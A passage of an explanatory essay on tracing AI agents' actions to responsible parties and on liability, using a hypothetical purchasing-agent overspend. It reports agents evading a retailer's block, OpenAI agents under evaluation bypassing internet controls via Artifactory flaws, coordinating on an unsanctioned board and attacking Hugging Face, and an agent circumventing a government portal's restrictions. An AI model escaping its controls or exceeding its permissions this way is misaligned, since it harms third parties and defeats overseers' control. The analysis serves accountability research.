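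The comparison has weaknesses. Yan added participants to the rule-setting group after random assignment had ended, and the difference from the model-assisted group was not statistically reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Some approvals may also have been deliberate, since a traveller might be glad of $12 insurance that the task did not mention. Yan therefore separates what a task authorises from what a user would like, a difference that a log containing only the approval does not record.

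Salerno and colleagues similarly recommend that tools distinguish what an agent may technically do from what its user intended, and avoid treating repeated approvals as a settled preference. If the company recorded the purpose of the standing permission, an investigator could argue that "supplies" for the workshop did not include a maintenance contract, but a person would have to make that judgement.

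### Several agents produce the outcome together

The pallet could also have arrived without any hostile text, careless approval or outdated permission. Suppose a stock agent overlooks a delivery and reports that the company is almost out of a part. A price agent reasonably forecasts that the part will cost more from Friday. The purchasing agent combines the two reports and tells the sub-agent to buy a pallet. Neither report alone would have led to the order.

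The delegation chain leaves out the stock agent and the price agent, because they supplied information and did not delegate anything. The graph of influences that Nian and colleagues propose for such cases would include both. With the delegation links added, it would look like this:

```text
employee          -- permission -------------------> purchasing agent
stock agent       -- report of low stock ----------> purchasing agent
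price agent       -- forecast ---------------------> purchasing agent
purchasing agent  -- permission and instruction ---> sub-agent
sub-agent         -- order for a pallet -----------> supplier
```

An investigator with this graph would check the stock report. With only the chain, they might conclude that the purchasing agent had chosen an unreasonable quantity, although its choice made sense given what it had received.

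Nian and colleagues note that a typical trace records what each step did but not what it relied on, so investigators have to infer many of the graph's links. Some links can be unexpected, because an agent that serves several users and keeps shared data can apply material from one user's work to another's, even without an attacker. The employee's order could then depend on an instruction that a colleague gave the week before and that does not appear in the employee's delegation chain.

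The graph also does not measure how much each party contributed. If either report alone would have triggered the order, rerunning the errand with one report removed at a time would change nothing, which would wrongly suggest that neither agent contributed. Automated failure attribution, which usually looks for a single decisive error, has the same problem.

Sometimes the cause is something that no agent did. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same Claude model. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents were told that the program should catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to decide how much safety to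 give up. Each team had a project manager agent, which divided the work into modules, and eight coding agents.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for teams than for single agents. The gap was 36 points with Opus 4.7 and 35 with Opus 4.6, but only about 5 with Opus 4.1 and 1 with Sonnet 4.6. Capability did not predict the gap in general. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, 3 points, in a second task that involved trading off views against misinformation in a news recommender.

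One possible reason, based on the transcripts of the sepsis task, is that agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, to discover that it was missing patients, and to attempt a repair when they did discover it. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who fail to help in an emergency because others are present. When they controlled for whether any agent had tested the program, found harm and tried to fix it, the gap across the five models shrank from 24 points to 4, so these behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of it. This association does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap, and it was weaker for the news recommender.

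An investigator who searched such a team's log for the agent at fault might find eight agents that had each completed their assigned module. The failure was that nobody checked the modules as a whole, and the log would not show this because it records only what the agents did.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably close the gap. Telling every coding agent that it was personally responsible for the whole system's safety did not reliably close it on the sepsis task either. Naming one coding agent as safety lead, with the power to change any file, raised the share of cases caught by an estimated 26 points over an ordinary team. Adding a safety document written by the project manager agent brought the improvement to 32 points. This combination was the most reliable remedy in both software tasks, although it left Opus 4.6 about 8 points short of a single agent on the news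 recommender. The study covers only Claude models, so other developers' agents may respond differently.

### Roles assigned in advance

A company could reply that it can decide beforehand who answers for what, so it does not need to find one decisive actor. In IMDA's example, senior leaders set the permitted uses of agents and the limits on their access to data. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents, cybersecurity teams set the baseline protections, and users have to follow the rules and report problems. The company could then make the cybersecurity team answer for injected text and the product team for the way its agents work together. It would also have to assign somebody to review old permissions.

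The strongest argument for this approach is that it covers omissions. If the product team has to test all the purchasing agents together every month, a missing test report is evidence that the team neglected its duty, and nobody has to prove which agent caused the pallet to arrive.

The results from Srinivasan and colleagues give this approach some support, because naming one safety lead worked better than making every agent responsible. However, they studied software agents, which cannot answer to a court or pay for the parts. The results also suggest that a job title alone is not enough. In another version of the sepsis experiment, the coding agents had to refer safety concerns to the project manager agent, which had no file-editing tools, and the gap remained. A human owner who cannot stop the purchasing agent or change its permissions may be just as ineffective, and holding that person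 accountable for the order would mean blaming someone who lacked control.

Assigned roles do not show the company what to repair, and neither does a rule that makes each department pay for its agents' orders. The company still needs the records and the graph to work that out and to judge whether the team could reasonably have prevented the fault.

The approach is weakest when agents from different organisations produce the outcome together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns that failures can emerge from interactions that no single organisation's controls cover. If the supplier's sales agent offers a discount for larger quantities and the purchasing agent keeps accepting, each company can name an owner for its own agent, but neither owner is responsible for the whole exchange unless the contract assigns that responsibility.

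## What deployed agents disclose and record today

A contract can assign responsibility for a deal between two companies' agents, but each company first has to notice that it is dealing with an agent. Most agents in use today do not disclose that they are agents. Much of the evidence for this comes from firms that sell bot protection, and these firms benefit if customers believe agents are hard to identify.

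### What outside services can see

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), an academic project with no such commercial interest, documents 30 prominent agents using public information and emails with their developers. It found that most of them do not disclose by default, to users or third parties, that they are AI. This finding gives each product equal weight regardless of its popularity, and it describes default settings rather than observed behaviour on particular sites.

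Arkose Labs, which sells fraud and bot prevention, found that 97.7% of the agent sessions it classed as legitimate included no verified disclosure of identity, according to Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*. The figure comes from its report for the third quarter of 2026, which covers activity it protects for customers, such as logins, registrations and checkouts. *Most AI Agents Don't Say Who They Are* (Hinton, 2026) describes the same result more narrowly, reporting that 2.3% of those sessions carried a verified Web Bot Auth signature. Under that standard, agents sign their requests cryptographically so that a website can check which product sent them.

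An agent that truthfully gave its name but signed nothing would still count towards the 97.7%, so the figure does not show that all those agents were hiding their identity.

The average also hides large differences between products. ChatGPT agent signed 78.4% of its sessions, and no other agent signed at scale. If ChatGPT agent signed its legitimate sessions at the same rate, it accounted for at most about 3% of all legitimate agent sessions (2.3 divided by 0.784). Nearly all the rest came from agents that rarely or never sign, so the average could rise quickly if one popular agent started signing.

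Arkose Labs has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a product that classifies agents by their behaviour. Its customers include Meta, and it describes Meta's personal agent, Muse, as a good agent that does not disclose itself. Arkose decides which sessions are legitimate and publishes only shares and multiples, so outsiders cannot check its classification. The count of signatures leaves less room for judgement, since a signature either verifies or does not. Only about one in 5,200 protected sessions came from a named agent.

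Even with a signed session, the supplier could not tell who authorised an order. Kevin Gosschalk, Arkose's chief executive, told Hinton that a signature identifies the company operating the agent but does not identify the user or show whether the user approved the action.

A name without a signature is weaker still, because anyone can use it. *Bots pose as AI agents, AI agents pose as humans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports data from the security vendor Cequence on an online marketplace that received 414,210 visits in one October week under the name of a widely used consumer agent. The visits came from attackers trying stolen passwords on the sign-in page, and every one returned an error. Across five industries, Cequence counted about two thirds as many visits from genuine agents that week.

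Genuine agents also pass as human users. In September, a personal agent began using a telecoms company's sites while identifying itself as an ordinary desktop browser. It signed in, completed multi-factor authentication, reviewed bills and added devices to shopping carts. Within three weeks it was making at least 19,000 requests a day.

The timing of a browser update identified this traffic as coming from a fleet of browsers. The company's customers took about two weeks to adopt the new version, but this traffic switched almost completely in about 48 hours, as it would if one operator had updated the whole fleet. A log of any single session might still have looked like a customer shopping by hand.

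Most visits by agents carry little risk. In a separate Cequence sample of 281,627 visits, 85% involved reading pages or comparing products. About one in seven went on to book, buy, sign in or manage an account, and for these a service may later need to know who gave permission.

### Amazon, Perplexity and the duty to disclose

In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that, Amazon says, shops without identifying itself. The agent is the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser, which can log in to a user's Amazon account and buy things on the user's instructions. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's complaint says that Amazon put up a technical barrier against Comet on 19 August 2025, and that within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. In *Demand to Cease and Desist*, Amazon's lawyer,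 Kaba (2025), accused Perplexity of having "persistently refused to operate transparently".

On 9 March 2026, a district court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction against Perplexity. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court thought Amazon was likely to win because it had not authorised Perplexity's access to its site, whether or not its customers had. An appeals court put the order on hold eight days later, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

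The same appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, vacated the injunction on 4 August. It held that the users, not Perplexity, "access" Amazon's computers under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against hacking, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). The court held this even though Perplexity's servers help to steer the assistant. The assistant sends them screenshots from the user's computer and receives instructions on how to navigate Amazon's site, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026).

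The court thus attributed the access to the person who had directed the software rather than to the company that built it and guided its steps. The ruling is significant for attribution, but it interprets one law at an early stage of the case and does not settle whether a shop can require agents to identify themselves.

Amazon's next attempt to block Perplexity failed on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September, relying on contract law instead of hacking law. In it, Amazon accuses Perplexity of making a claim to the Ninth Circuit that was inconsistent with evidence from Perplexity's own servers, so the case may partly depend on records that Perplexity holds. The question of disclosure remained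 open after that filing.

Amazon had started blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complains, among other things, that Muse does not identify itself while browsing. Customers who sent Muse to shop saw a message about an "unauthorized AI agent", although they had authorised it themselves. Amazon holds that an agent needs the shop's permission as well as the customer's to make a purchase.

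Amazon wants such agents to "operate openly and respect service provider decisions about whether or not to participate". These demands are linked for developers, because an agent that identifies itself is easier to block. Amazon's block of Muse shows that it can recognise the agent at least some of the time without its cooperation, so an agent that doesn't identify itself may still be blocked. But the risk may be lower than for an agent that signs every request, which could help explain why so few do.

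### What organisations record about their own agents

A company can keep good records of its own agents without an outside agent's cooperation, but surveys suggest that many do not. Arkose Labs (2026) published a survey of 300 security leaders in March. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) reports that only 26% were very confident that they could prove an agent had caused an incident.

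The question measures confidence, and nobody tested whether the respondents could produce the proof. Some of the other 74% may have been fairly confident. It also covers only whether an agent caused the incident. For the €7,200 order, the company would have to establish that and then find out who had authorised the agent to spend money, and how much, so the share of companies that could do both may be lower. Arkose, which sells protection against agents, used the same survey to argue that companies spend too little on it.

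Other figures concern the credentials that agents use. Stojan cites a research note from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, with these results:

| Practice or problem | Share of organisations |
|---|---|
| Rely on shared service accounts for agents | 43% |
| Let agents operate under a human user's identity | 31% |
| Say agents sometimes or often inherit access meant for people or other systems | 52% |
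| Cannot reliably tell agent activity from human activity in logs | 68% |

An organisation may use shared accounts for some agents and employees' identities for others, so adding the first two figures to get 74% may count some organisations twice. The last figure is the most serious for attribution, because an investigator who cannot tell an agent from an employee cannot move on to the question of permission.

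These percentages are rough at best. The note is labelled as AI-assisted and not formally reviewed, and it combines vendor-sponsored surveys that used different methods. Stojan's article is contributed content and gives no sample sizes for the percentages. The general picture is still believable because the weakness has an ordinary cause. Jai Dargan, who runs the identity company Hydden, points out that existing identity tools follow events such as hiring and departures. An agent that exists for a minute will not appear in a quarterly review of accounts.

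Records of what users asked their personal agents to do may soon become harder to obtain. Hinton reports that Muse is due to add end-to-end encryption, which will prevent even Meta from seeing a user's instructions. This protects privacy, but if a user denied having asked for a purchase, neither the shop nor Meta could produce the request. They would have to infer it from what the agent did.

### What developers publish and what their software supports

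A company choosing a purchasing agent will often struggle to find out in advance what the agent records. The *2025 AI Agent Index*, which covers 30 agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related fields. Only four agents had their own published formal safety and evaluation documents, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

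The Index measures what developers publish, and a developer could keep excellent logs without describing them anywhere. Nian and colleagues propose an "Auditability Card" to fill this gap, a short standard report on how well an agent system supports an audit. It would be based on the model cards that developers already use to document AI models.

Open-source software is easier to examine because anyone can read the code. Nian and colleagues report 617 security findings, 269 of them critical, in six prominent open-source agent projects. They describe the count as a lower bound and treat the findings as evidence that many projects do not meet even the basic security conditions for auditability.

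Security flaws can undermine attribution, since an attacker might use one to take over an agent or rewrite its log. But the number of flaws is a poor measure of how well a system attributes actions. A project with no reported flaws might still never record who authorised anything. The total also depends on the size of the projects and on what the scan looks for. As Nian and colleagues acknowledge, inspecting code and configuration before deployment cannot establish what a system will record when it runs.

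Only two of the existing approaches that Nian and colleagues reviewed offer tamper-evident or cryptographically protected records, and none meets all five of their conditions for an audit. Current traces rarely show retries, approvals or handovers between agents as distinct phases. Nian and colleagues developed Aegis, a system meant to fix part of this problem, so they too have an interest in showing that the problem exists.

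### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Five Questions Security Teams Must Be Able to Answer* (Goli, 2026) explains that controls were supposed to keep the agents from reaching the internet directly. The agents bypassed these controls by exploiting vulnerabilities in Artifactory, an internal service that manages software packages.

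Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI connected its own agents to it on 20 July. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated and found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and that roughly 700 of them went on to take part in the attack.

The evidence was therefore enough to establish whose agents they were and roughly how many took part. It also left little doubt that the agents had gone beyond what OpenAI allowed, because OpenAI had authorised an evaluation and the controls on internet access marked one limit of that evaluation. Establishing this did not require searching old messages for an instruction, as the company might have to do for its €5,000 limit.

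It is harder to tell what led each agent to join in. With so many agents exchanging messages, any of them may have acted on text another wrote, so Goli wants a record of what each agent read.

Attribution also took far longer to reach the affected organisation in another case involving OpenAI. On 18 June, an OpenAI agent researching government spending on medicines got round access restrictions on an Australian government portal and opened non-public files. Services Australia, the agency concerned, was not notified until 10 September, twelve weeks later. Even a complete operator's log does not help the affected organisation until someone reads it and passes on what it shows.

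## From an attributed action to the party that pays

According to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026), Services Australia now knows that an OpenAI agent opened its non-public files, and OpenAI has apologised. This does not settle whether OpenAI owes compensation. A negligence claim generally requires proof that the defendant owed a duty, breached it and caused a loss, and a contract claim requires proof of an agreement. Attribution can provide part of that proof. Flanagan writes that if an agent exceeds a travel budget, knowing who was involved and what authority they had would "presumably help" someone decide who should bear the consequences.

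How much attribution a claimant needs depends on the liability rule. If the law makes a company pay for every order its software places, a supplier claiming payment has to identify only the company. If the law makes people pay for carelessness, the supplier also has to find out who configured the ordering system and which precautions they left out.

### Contracts made by software

Under the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which nearly every state has adopted, two software programs ("electronic agents") can form a binding contract even if no person reviews their actions or the terms. A party can attribute an electronic record to someone in any manner, including by showing that a security procedure worked. The sub-agent's signed token would therefore be useful evidence.

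However, the program is not legally an agent. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A human buyer who exceeds their authority may have to compensate the supplier personally, but the sub-agent has no money and nobody can sue it, so the dispute over the €7,200 is between the company and the supplier.

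Many legal systems protect an outsider who reasonably relied on an appearance of authority that the principal created. If the company had paid for the purchasing agent's orders for months, it would probably still have to pay for an order above a €5,000 limit that the supplier knew nothing about. The supplier would have a much weaker case if it had received a token stating the limit.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024, which countries can copy into their own law. It lets the parties agree on how to attribute an automated system's actions, and otherwise attributes them to the person who uses the system to perform them. Under an optional provision, the other party cannot rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. This might apply to a €7,200 order after a year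 of €300 orders, but probably not to the same order after several for €4,900.

When software makes a bad bargain, courts may also have to decide whose knowledge counts. In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a trading platform had cancelled cryptocurrency trades that programs made at about 250 times the market rate. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer knew, found that the programmer had not known the other traders were mistaken, and held the platform in breach of contract. The majority relied on the program being deterministic, so that the same input always produced the same output. A language model can respond differently to the same text, and whoever wrote the purchasing agent's instructions may never have thought about an order like Thursday's.

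### *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and later developments

In November 2022, after his grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. Air Canada's policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, did not allow applications after travel. Moffatt applied after his flight and did not get the discount.

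Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal in February 2024, said this implied that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held the airline responsible for everything on its website, found negligent misrepresentation, and awarded Moffatt C$812.02, including interest and fees.

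Moffatt needed proof of what the chatbot had told him, and he had kept a screenshot. He did not have to explain why it gave the wrong answer or which version he had used. The tribunal handles small claims, and its decisions do not bind other courts. The chatbot only gave advice, so the case does not settle what happens when an agent places an order beyond its limit.

Liability can also reach the firm that supplies the software. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in July 2024 that a rejected job applicant could pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose screening tools employers use. The judge accepted that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday if the allegations were true, and that this could make Workday their agent under discrimination law. The judge did not find that Workday had discriminated. Under a different law, the Ninth Circuit's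 decision in August 2026 attributed access to Amazon's computers to Perplexity's users rather than to Perplexity. Neither case supports a rule that the developer or the user always pays.

Regulators have been firmer about the agents themselves. *AI agents* (Neely, 2026) quotes an official at the UK's data protection regulator who said in October that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance". The regulator was making enquiries and had not found a breach.

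An Australian parliamentary committee on AI tabled its final report on 24 November 2026. As summarised in Neely's *An agent's account of what it did is not a record* (2026), Recommendation 22 is that legal frameworks must be able to hold a person or company accountable when AI agents carry out tasks for which that person or company would otherwise be responsible. None of the committee's more than 40 recommendations is law yet, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*.

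The recommendation fits the order for parts well, because buying parts is the company's own task. From Neely's summary, it is less clear how it would apply to something nobody assigned, such as opening non-public files, as the OpenAI agent did. PM&C's review of that incident, *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, includes a section on criminal offences. According to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026), the review raised possible criminal-law changes for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct. Under an offence of that kind, a prosecutor might have to show only whose agent it was and which precautions were missing, without finding an employee who intended the harm.

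Contracts can shift the loss again. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), the UK parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights criticises large developers' freedom to pass liability to the organisations that deploy their systems. Those organisations often have fewer resources and less ability to prevent harm, and the committee wants responsibility to rest with those best able to prevent it. In *Autonomous AI agents are acting without legal accountability, ACM council warns*, Compare the Cloud reports that a policy council of the computing society ACM found that neither the cyber security agencies' guidance on agents nor a White House framework fully resolves who is accountable.

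### Which AI acted

These rules all assume that somebody can connect the act to a person or company. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, call this connection "thin" identity. They argue that the law will also need "thick" identity, which means dividing AI systems into lasting units with coherent goals, so that penalties reach whatever chose the harmful act.

In a hypothetical case set in 2030, a user lets an AI agent speed up a slow home internet connection. The agent starts 17 copies of itself, consults a service built on another company's model, and sends small open-source models to examine nearby routers. Three months later, investigators report that the user's network has been connecting through a defence contractor's access point. Nobody claims the version of the agent recorded in the log, and the small models shut down long ago.

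Even with a complete log, it would be hard to say how many AIs were involved. The 17 copies started out identical, but each had its own task and memory. Two copies of one model may compete because their prompts differ, and models from different companies may work together towards one goal. An agent can also change its model, instructions and memory piece by piece until nothing of the original is left. An agent's behaviour may not reveal its goals, and nobody can yet read them reliably from the model's internal calculations.

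Arbel and colleagues use identical twins, Anna and Betty, to explain why the boundaries matter. Suppose people blame Anna whenever either twin does wrong. If Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna won't deter Betty. If each twin is content as long as one of them succeeds, punishing either one alone won't work either. A penalty therefore has to cover everyone who shares the goal and nobody else. If the company cancelled the sub-agent's access but left two copies running with the same faulty instructions, the penalty would not cover the agents still acting on those instructions.

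Thin identity is enough for the €7,200 order because the company exists, can pay, and could have made its ordering system enforce the limit. Thick identity matters more when no person could reasonably have prevented the act. In those cases, the argument for it depends on whether AI systems respond to penalties.

### The A-corp proposal

Their solution is the "algorithmic corporation", or A-corp, a legal entity that humans own and AI systems run. It could own property, make contracts, sue and face lawsuits. It would work like this:

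1. The owners register the A-corp, disclose their identities and give it some assets. A public registry stores its identifier and its public keys.
2. A managing AI receives a private key with full power over the A-corp.
3. The manager issues narrower tokens to other AIs, such as permission to spend up to €5,000 until Friday.
4. Anyone dealing with one of these AIs checks its signature and permissions against the registry. A request outside the permission fails, much as a card payment fails above the card's limit.
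5. After a dispute, investigators trace the token to the managing key, the A-corp and its owners.

Suppose the company had set up an A-corp with €20,000 to buy its parts. The supplier's check would have rejected the €7,200 order. But if the managing AI had issued a token for €7,200 by mistake, the A-corp would owe the full price. It could not argue that the sub-agent had exceeded its role, because the law would recognise only the A-corp's signed acts. Nobody would have to decide whether the sub-agent on Thursday was the same AI as the one on Monday.

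The technology for this closely resembles the signed tokens and delegation chains already in development. The new parts are legal: an entity with its own assets, a public register of owners, and a rule about which acts count as the entity's own.

Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to produce thick identity without anyone having to define it. AIs need money and computing power to achieve their goals, so a manager would give broad powers only to AIs that share its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would run out of money. This prediction relies mainly on an analogy with human firms. Arbel and colleagues also offer an online simulation in which language models respond to changing legal penalties, but no A-corp has operated in a real market.

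One objection is that the proposal treats AIs as if they had fears and desires. Arbel and colleagues reply that the proposal only requires a system to adjust its behaviour when the costs change, whether or not it feels anything. That answers the philosophical objection, but a penalty might still have little effect if the purchasing agent omitted the limit from its message by mistake, because the agent never weighed the overspend against the penalty.

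Another worry is that an AI with hidden aims could behave well, accumulate assets and then turn on its owners. They answer that such an AI would seek resources anyway, that the law can monitor and confiscate an A-corp's property, and that other A-corps would have a stake in preserving order. But confiscation comes too late if the AI has already spent the money on something irreversible. A further worry is that A-corps would concentrate wealth in AI hands. They reply that the gains from automation will go somewhere in any case, and that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money. This assumes voters and governments would keep enough power to do so.

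The owners' limited liability could leave victims unpaid. Owners would normally lose only what they had put in, so a company could give an A-corp €5,000 and let it take on much larger risks. Courts can already hold owners personally liable when they give an entity too little capital or use it to hide fraud, and Arbel and colleagues would accept unlimited liability if experience showed it was needed. They prefer to start with limited liability because it would encourage people to use A-corps. They also mention that criminals might switch between identities, but don't address this in their replies to objections.

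They think voluntary registration would not be enough, because a pedestrian hit by an AI-driven car never had a chance to check its credentials, and some traders prefer not to know whom they are dealing with. They would therefore require agents that take economically significant actions to register, and businesses to verify them. Businesses that fail to check might be jointly liable, so the supplier could share responsibility for an order it accepted without verifying the agent.

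### Why a company might prefer poor records

Keeping records carries a legal risk, because a log that clears a company in one dispute may prove its fault in another. Arbel and colleagues point out that, other things being equal, anyone who makes or uses AIs has a reason to prefer that nobody can trace the AIs' actions back to them.

For a company that looks only at its own costs, recording is worthwhile if

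C < n × L × (q₀ − q₁)

Here C is the yearly cost of the records, n the number of disputes per year, L the amount at stake in each, q₀ the chance of losing a dispute without records, and q₁ the chance of losing it with them. The right-hand side is the expected loss that the records avoid.

Suppose the records cost €6,000 a year, mostly in staff time, and the company has ten disputes a year over €2,200 each. It loses 50% of them without the records and 40% with them. The records therefore reduce its expected losses by €2,200 a year (10 × €2,200 × 0.1), which is less than they cost, so the company is better off without them.

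The supplier may benefit more. Suppose the same records save it €4,500 a year in investigations and unpaid invoices, after subtracting the cost of the disputes it now loses. Together the two companies gain €6,700 from records that cost €6,000, but the buyer alone would not pay for them. The supplier could solve this by offering a discount of between €3,800 and €4,500 a year to customers that keep such records. A stranger whom an agent harms has no contract with the buyer, so they cannot offer such a discount.

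Companies have a better reason to pay for limits that stop a bad order, because they keep the money those limits save. Neely describes a demonstration by the software company ServiceNow in which an agent could approve refunds below $25. A refund of $18 went through, and a control outside the model stopped one of $40. The control also left a record, so a company that protects its own money this way may also get some evidence.

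Neely thinks a chat log is enough for an agent that only drafts summaries or books meetings. For such an agent, L in the formula is close to zero. He thinks more is needed once an agent spends money, commits the business to something or advises a customer.

### When missing evidence counts against the company

A court or legislature can change this calculation by presuming that a company is at fault if it cannot produce evidence. Suppose this raises the company's chance of losing without records from 50% to 90%. The table also includes a company whose records usually show that it was at fault:

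| Rule and records | Lost without records | Lost with records | Expected loss avoided per year | Worth €6,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No presumption, records mostly help | 50% | 40% | €2,200 | No |
| No presumption, records mostly hurt | 50% | 60% | −€2,200 | No |
| Presumption, records mostly help | 90% | 40% | €11,000 | Yes |
| Presumption, records mostly hurt | 90% | 60% | €6,600 | Yes, narrowly |

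Under the presumption, even the company with the embarrassing records does better by keeping them. But once a dispute has begun and the company knows what the log contains, it may gain by hiding an entry. If the entry would certainly lose the company the case, hiding it leaves a 10% chance of winning, worth €220. An outside receipt makes the entry harder to hide.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, contains a presumption of this kind. It applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 9 December 2026, and Article 4 counts software as a product. Under Article 9, a claimant who presents a plausible case can ask a court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal". If the defendant fails to disclose it, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective, but the defendant can rebut the presumption.

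The claimant still has to prove the damage and, in general, that the defect caused it. Where technical complexity makes the proof excessively difficult, Article 10 requires the court to presume a defect, a causal link or both if the claimant shows that they are likely.

The wording of Article 9 seems to leave a gap for companies that never kept a log, since they never had one at their disposal. Another part of Article 10 partly closes this gap by requiring courts to presume a defect if the product breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the damage in question, and the directive's preamble mentions products that lack logging functions required by law. The presumption could strengthen the AI Act's logging duties for high-risk systems once they apply, but it would add little for an ordinary purchasing agent, which those duties don't cover.

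The directive would not help anyone recover the €2,200. Only natural persons can claim under it, for death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It does not cover purely financial losses or damage to property used exclusively for professional purposes. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have brought a similar presumption into negligence claims involving AI, but the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

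### The moral crumple zone

Even with more evidence and stricter rules, the wrong person can be blamed. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how responsibility for an automated system's failure can fall on a human who had little control over it. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the nearest operator takes the blame, which protects the technology and its makers.

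One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice had blocked its speed sensors, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, suddenly had to take over. Elish argues that accounts centred on pilot error gave too little weight to the automation, which had left the pilots less prepared to intervene.

The death of Elaine Herzberg in Arizona in 2018 is harder to classify. An Uber test car struck her while driving itself with a safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, behind the wheel. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but Vasquez later pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. Federal investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but also that Uber had inadequate safety procedures and did not properly monitor its drivers. There were grounds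 for blaming Vasquez, but Uber's failures were also part of the cause.

A rule that every agent must have a named human owner could produce the same result in an office. The employee's name is on the €7,200 order, but the engineer who failed to make the ordering system check the limit may not appear in the log, so the employee can become the easiest person to blame.

One reply is that the named person need not be the one who pays. Air Canada paid Moffatt, and nobody had to identify an employee who had set up the chatbot. Employment law can also protect workers from their employer's claims. In German courts, employees generally owe nothing for slight negligence, part of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually the full loss only for gross negligence or intent. These rules limit what the employee owes, but they may not prevent a bad performance review.

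Better records can also clear the employee. The token with the €5,000 limit is the employee's best evidence, and the ordering system's configuration would show who could have stopped the order. This works only if the company records its design choices as carefully as its employees' clicks, and if the employee can obtain those records. If only the company can search the logs, they may help it build a case against the employee.

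The most persuasive reply is that responsibility should follow control. The Joint Committee on Human Rights applies this principle to developers and deployers, and it works equally well inside a company. Arbel and colleagues add that making someone pay for harm they had no practical way to prevent deters nothing and may be unfair. If an agent's named owner lacks the control needed to prevent harm, they should serve only as a contact point, and the company should bear the loss.

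### Who pays for the overspend

The company may lose less than €2,200. If it would have bought the extra parts in January anyway, it has only paid early. If it can resell them for €1,500, it loses €700. The supplier has more at stake, because it could lose the whole €7,200 sale if the order does not bind the company at all.

The likely result between the two companies depends on the investigator's finding and on what the supplier could see when it accepted the order. National law and the contract could change any of these entries:

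| Finding | Supplier saw no limit | Supplier saw a €5,000 limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limit exceeded | The company probably has to pay if it had made the agent appear authorised | The company has a good case for refusing the order |
| Increase approved | The company pays | The company pays, because the manager authorised the order |
| Undecidable | The company probably has to pay, because the supplier relied on appearances | The result may depend on which side has to prove the increase |

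On the facts so far, the employee should not have to pay in any of these cases. The permission was for €5,000, and the employee neither raised that amount nor controlled the ordering system. If a manager approved the increase, the company got the order it authorised and has no overspend to recover.

If the agents exceeded the limit and the company has to pay the supplier, the company may be able to recover its loss from the firm that provided the ordering system. It would have to show that the firm had promised to enforce token limits, that the token contained the €5,000 limit, and that the system ignored it. Even then, if a clause capped the firm's liability at €500, the company would bear €200 of a €700 loss. If the company's own staff had switched the check off, it would probably have no claim.

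The company might lose this claim too if its authorisation log had a gap, because it could not prove which limit applied on Thursday. It could reduce the risk by agreeing with the supplier that an order binds the company only if the token covers the full amount. The supplier would then have a financial reason to check the limit before shipping the parts and to keep a copy of the token.
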